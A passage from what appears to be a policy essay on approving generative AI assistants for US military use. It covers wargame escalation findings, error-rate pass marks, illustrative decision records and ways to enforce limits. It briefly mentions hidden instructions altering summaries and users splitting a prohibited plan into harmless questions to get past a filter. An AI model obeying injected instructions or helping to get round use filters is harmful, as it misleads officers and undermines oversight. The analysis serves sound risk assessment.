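Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They reran a version of the 2024 game with one small model and found that asking it to consider de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its word choices less random cut the score by up to 48%.

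Elbaum and Panter's result is a good reason to test an assistant with its actual instructions, since a few dozen words made such a difference. It is weaker evidence that the instructions improved the advice. As they acknowledge, the game did not measure whether nations achieved their goals, and a model that always surrendered would have scored very well. If a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, a user's impatient wording might undo some of that effect.

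The simulations show that advice about force can depend on the model, the wording and chance, and that a test may not reveal how the model answers in use. These findings are enough to withhold certification, because the official has to show that the advice is reliable. Proof of danger isn't required, and the simulations don't show that GenAI.mil will push officers toward war.

Exercise planning is different because a bad option usually wastes only training time. The DASH experiments suggest that specialized tools can help with this work, so a pilot is reasonable. For real operations, a model would have to produce about 3,000 sets of options without a serious error to meet the pass mark set earlier.

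An office can't set a pass mark for advice on whether to use force until experts agree on what a good answer is. It could start by collecting many experts' answers to the same scenarios, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for future work. If experts mostly agreed on some kinds of case, testers could at least measure how often an assistant's answers differed from theirs. In the meantime, an assistant might help a legal adviser find a paragraph in the rules of engagement, since this counts as a regulation answer and can meet the conditions for that use.

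### Decision records for the three example uses

An official needs to record the verdict in a form others can challenge. Jin (2025) proposes claims-based assurance for defense AI, in which an office breaks a broad statement like "the assistant is safe" into specific claims and attaches evidence to each. The records below apply this approach to the three example uses, with invented results.

| Entry | Inspection summary | Travel question | Exercise plan options |
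|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3 serious errors in 300 summaries | 30 wrong in 1,000 | 1 set in 46 broke a limit |
| Attacks | Hidden instructions changed 6 of 200 summaries | Travelers got a wrong "yes" in 4 of 200 tries | False road data not yet tested |
| Staff | Officers caught 72 of 80 planted errors | Travelers caught 80% of wrong answers | Only two planners took part |
| Tester | Specialists from another command | Specialists from outside the program | The planning office itself |
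| Verdict | Approve with conditions | Approve with conditions | Pilot only |
| Conditions | Officer lists failed items before reading the draft, and contractors' statements stay out of the upload | Current regulations only, with a cited paragraph, and overseas moves go to a clerk | No real operations, and a second planner recalculates everything |
| Expires | After six months or a model change | After six months or a model change | When the exercise ends |
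| Suspend if | An officer misses an omitted safety defect | A monthly sample of 200 contains 20 errors | Anyone uses an unchecked option |

Each record also needs the exact configuration and the name of the official who signed it.

The travel assistant passes. It made 30 errors in 1,000 answers, so its true error rate is probably below about 4.1%, and the limit is 5%. At 10,000 questions a year, travelers would fail to notice about 60 wrong answers, and the office can tolerate 100. However, the test included only 50 questions about overseas moves. Even with two of those wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 12%, so a clerk will continue to handle those questions for now.

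The inspection summary does not meet its original limit of 1% serious errors, which assumed that officers would catch half of them. Three errors in 300 summaries are too many to show that the rate is below 1%. But officers who first listed the failed items themselves caught 90% of planted errors, and with that catch rate the same formula gives a limit of 5 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 5%. The test supports an error rate below about 2.6%, which would be within the limit even if the true catch rate were only 82%, since the limit would then be about 2.8%. The use can therefore be approved only as long as officers make the list. If the list takes so long that the assistant saves no time, the office has no reason to use the assistant.

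The plan options meet the 10% limit for broken constraints, but only that part of the evidence is close to complete. Nobody has compared the options blind with the staff's own, and the office tested its own work. A pilot would let the office gather the missing evidence during exercises it had already planned.

### The case for general access

Supporters of general access would object that this is a lot of paperwork for a tool millions of people already use at home. OpenAI argued in its GenAI.mil announcement that people who defend the country "should have access to the best tools available."

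The best argument for letting staff experiment without prior approval may be that nobody at headquarters can predict what the tool is good for. A maintenance sergeant may find that the assistant turns a confusing parts manual into a clear checklist, a use that an approval board would never have thought to test. Case studies can then spread such discoveries to other units. If staff must ask permission first, many of these experiments won't happen.

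Delay also wastes staff time. If the assistant saved each of half a million regular users five minutes a day, about a fifth of what British staff reported, waiting six months would lose about 5 million hours of work. A hidden error in a memo would have to do considerable harm to outweigh that.

Staff who can't use an official assistant may also use private chatbots on their phones, which was already a concern for CDAO's generative AI task force. The department then loses control of sensitive data and can't sample the answers or trace a fault, so an approved product with a 4% error rate could well be safer than an unapproved one with a 3% error rate.

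Under general access, the user is responsible for the result. The Marine Corps guide from Semper Admin Portal makes users accountable for anything they produce with GenAI.mil and requires them to verify every fact, citation and figure. This rule is simple and resembles how armies treat other office tools, since an officer who signs a memo is responsible for a wrong number in it even if the number came from a spreadsheet.

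### The case for approval use by use

The spreadsheet comparison is weaker than it looks because a spreadsheet, unlike a chat model, does not usually invent numbers or leave them out. Holding users accountable for omissions gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't help them find what is missing.

Individual responsibility also works poorly at scale. If an assistant gives 500 travelers the same wrong answer about rental cars, each traveler is responsible for one bad claim, but nobody is clearly responsible for the assistant's error. When each use is approved separately, a named official has accepted the error rate and has the authority to suspend the use.

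USAi's *Rules of Behavior*, which govern the civilian counterpart to GenAI.mil, ask users to review benchmarks and choose the right model for their use. This may suit a programmer, but it makes little sense for thousands of travel clerks to evaluate models separately.

Section 1533 leans toward approval by use, since it requires a process for approving use cases. It also makes CDAO the functional lead for business systems that use AI, so CDAO would probably set the standards for much of the drafting and regulation work on a portal it promotes. For medicine or intelligence, the department could choose leads with more relevant expertise, and the law requires it to consider expertise in that choice.

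This approach would be slow because there are so many uses to approve. Staff would wait months for permission to do harmless things, and many would stop asking. A compromise is possible, though. Earlier Pentagon guidance urged offices to document the risks of specific uses and decide which were acceptable, instead of banning the tools, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop. It also held users accountable for the outcome.

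### Whether limits hold in one text box

A middle course is to give everyone the assistant for routine drafting and for summaries they read themselves. Offices would then allow conditional uses in groups, as each group passed its tests, and restrict the rest. Most of the 5 million hours would probably still be saved, because much of the time savings that staff report comes from writing and summarizing. The restrictions would be difficult to enforce because the same text box accepts requests for newsletters and for advice on airstrikes.

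Written rules are the easiest limit to impose. The Canadian list is short enough to remember, and honest users will mostly follow a rule they understand. But users have to notice when their task has changed. The same request, "Rank these three supply routes," is permitted in an exercise and prohibited in a real operation.

Limits on what data users may enter are easier to state but match the risk poorly. The Marine Corps rules permit "medical information" and prohibit "protected health information," so a supervisor has to decide which term covers a sergeant's knee injury. A user can also ask for advice on starting a war without entering any restricted data.

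A filter for prohibited uses would probably raise many false alarms, like filters for hostile documents. It could also miss a plan that a user splits into harmless questions about distances, bridges and fuel. The filter is more useful for warning users or sending them to an approved agent than for blocking prohibited uses.

Limits enforced outside the chat window are more dependable. If the assistant has no connection to the system that issues orders, a person has to carry its plan there. The organization that receives the work can also refuse anything that arrives without proof of the required check. An operations center could reject any movement plan that lacks a second planner's calculations, and a promotion board could require supervisors to certify that they checked each evaluation against the full record. These checks work even if the user doesn't disclose using the assistant, because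 they apply to every plan and evaluation.

GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network, which keeps out most of the material for real operations. This strong limit may soon disappear. When the department extends commercial models to its secret networks, planners will have both the assistant and the operational documents there. It would be sensible to have the checks in operations centers working before then.

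Testers can also measure whether limits on use work. They could give 50 staff a normal day's work with a few prohibited tasks mixed in, and record who stops, who rewords the request and who turns to a phone instead. If 20 of them finish a prohibited task with the assistant, the office should treat that use as available to all staff. It then has to either accept the resulting errors or remove the documents or connections that make the use possible.
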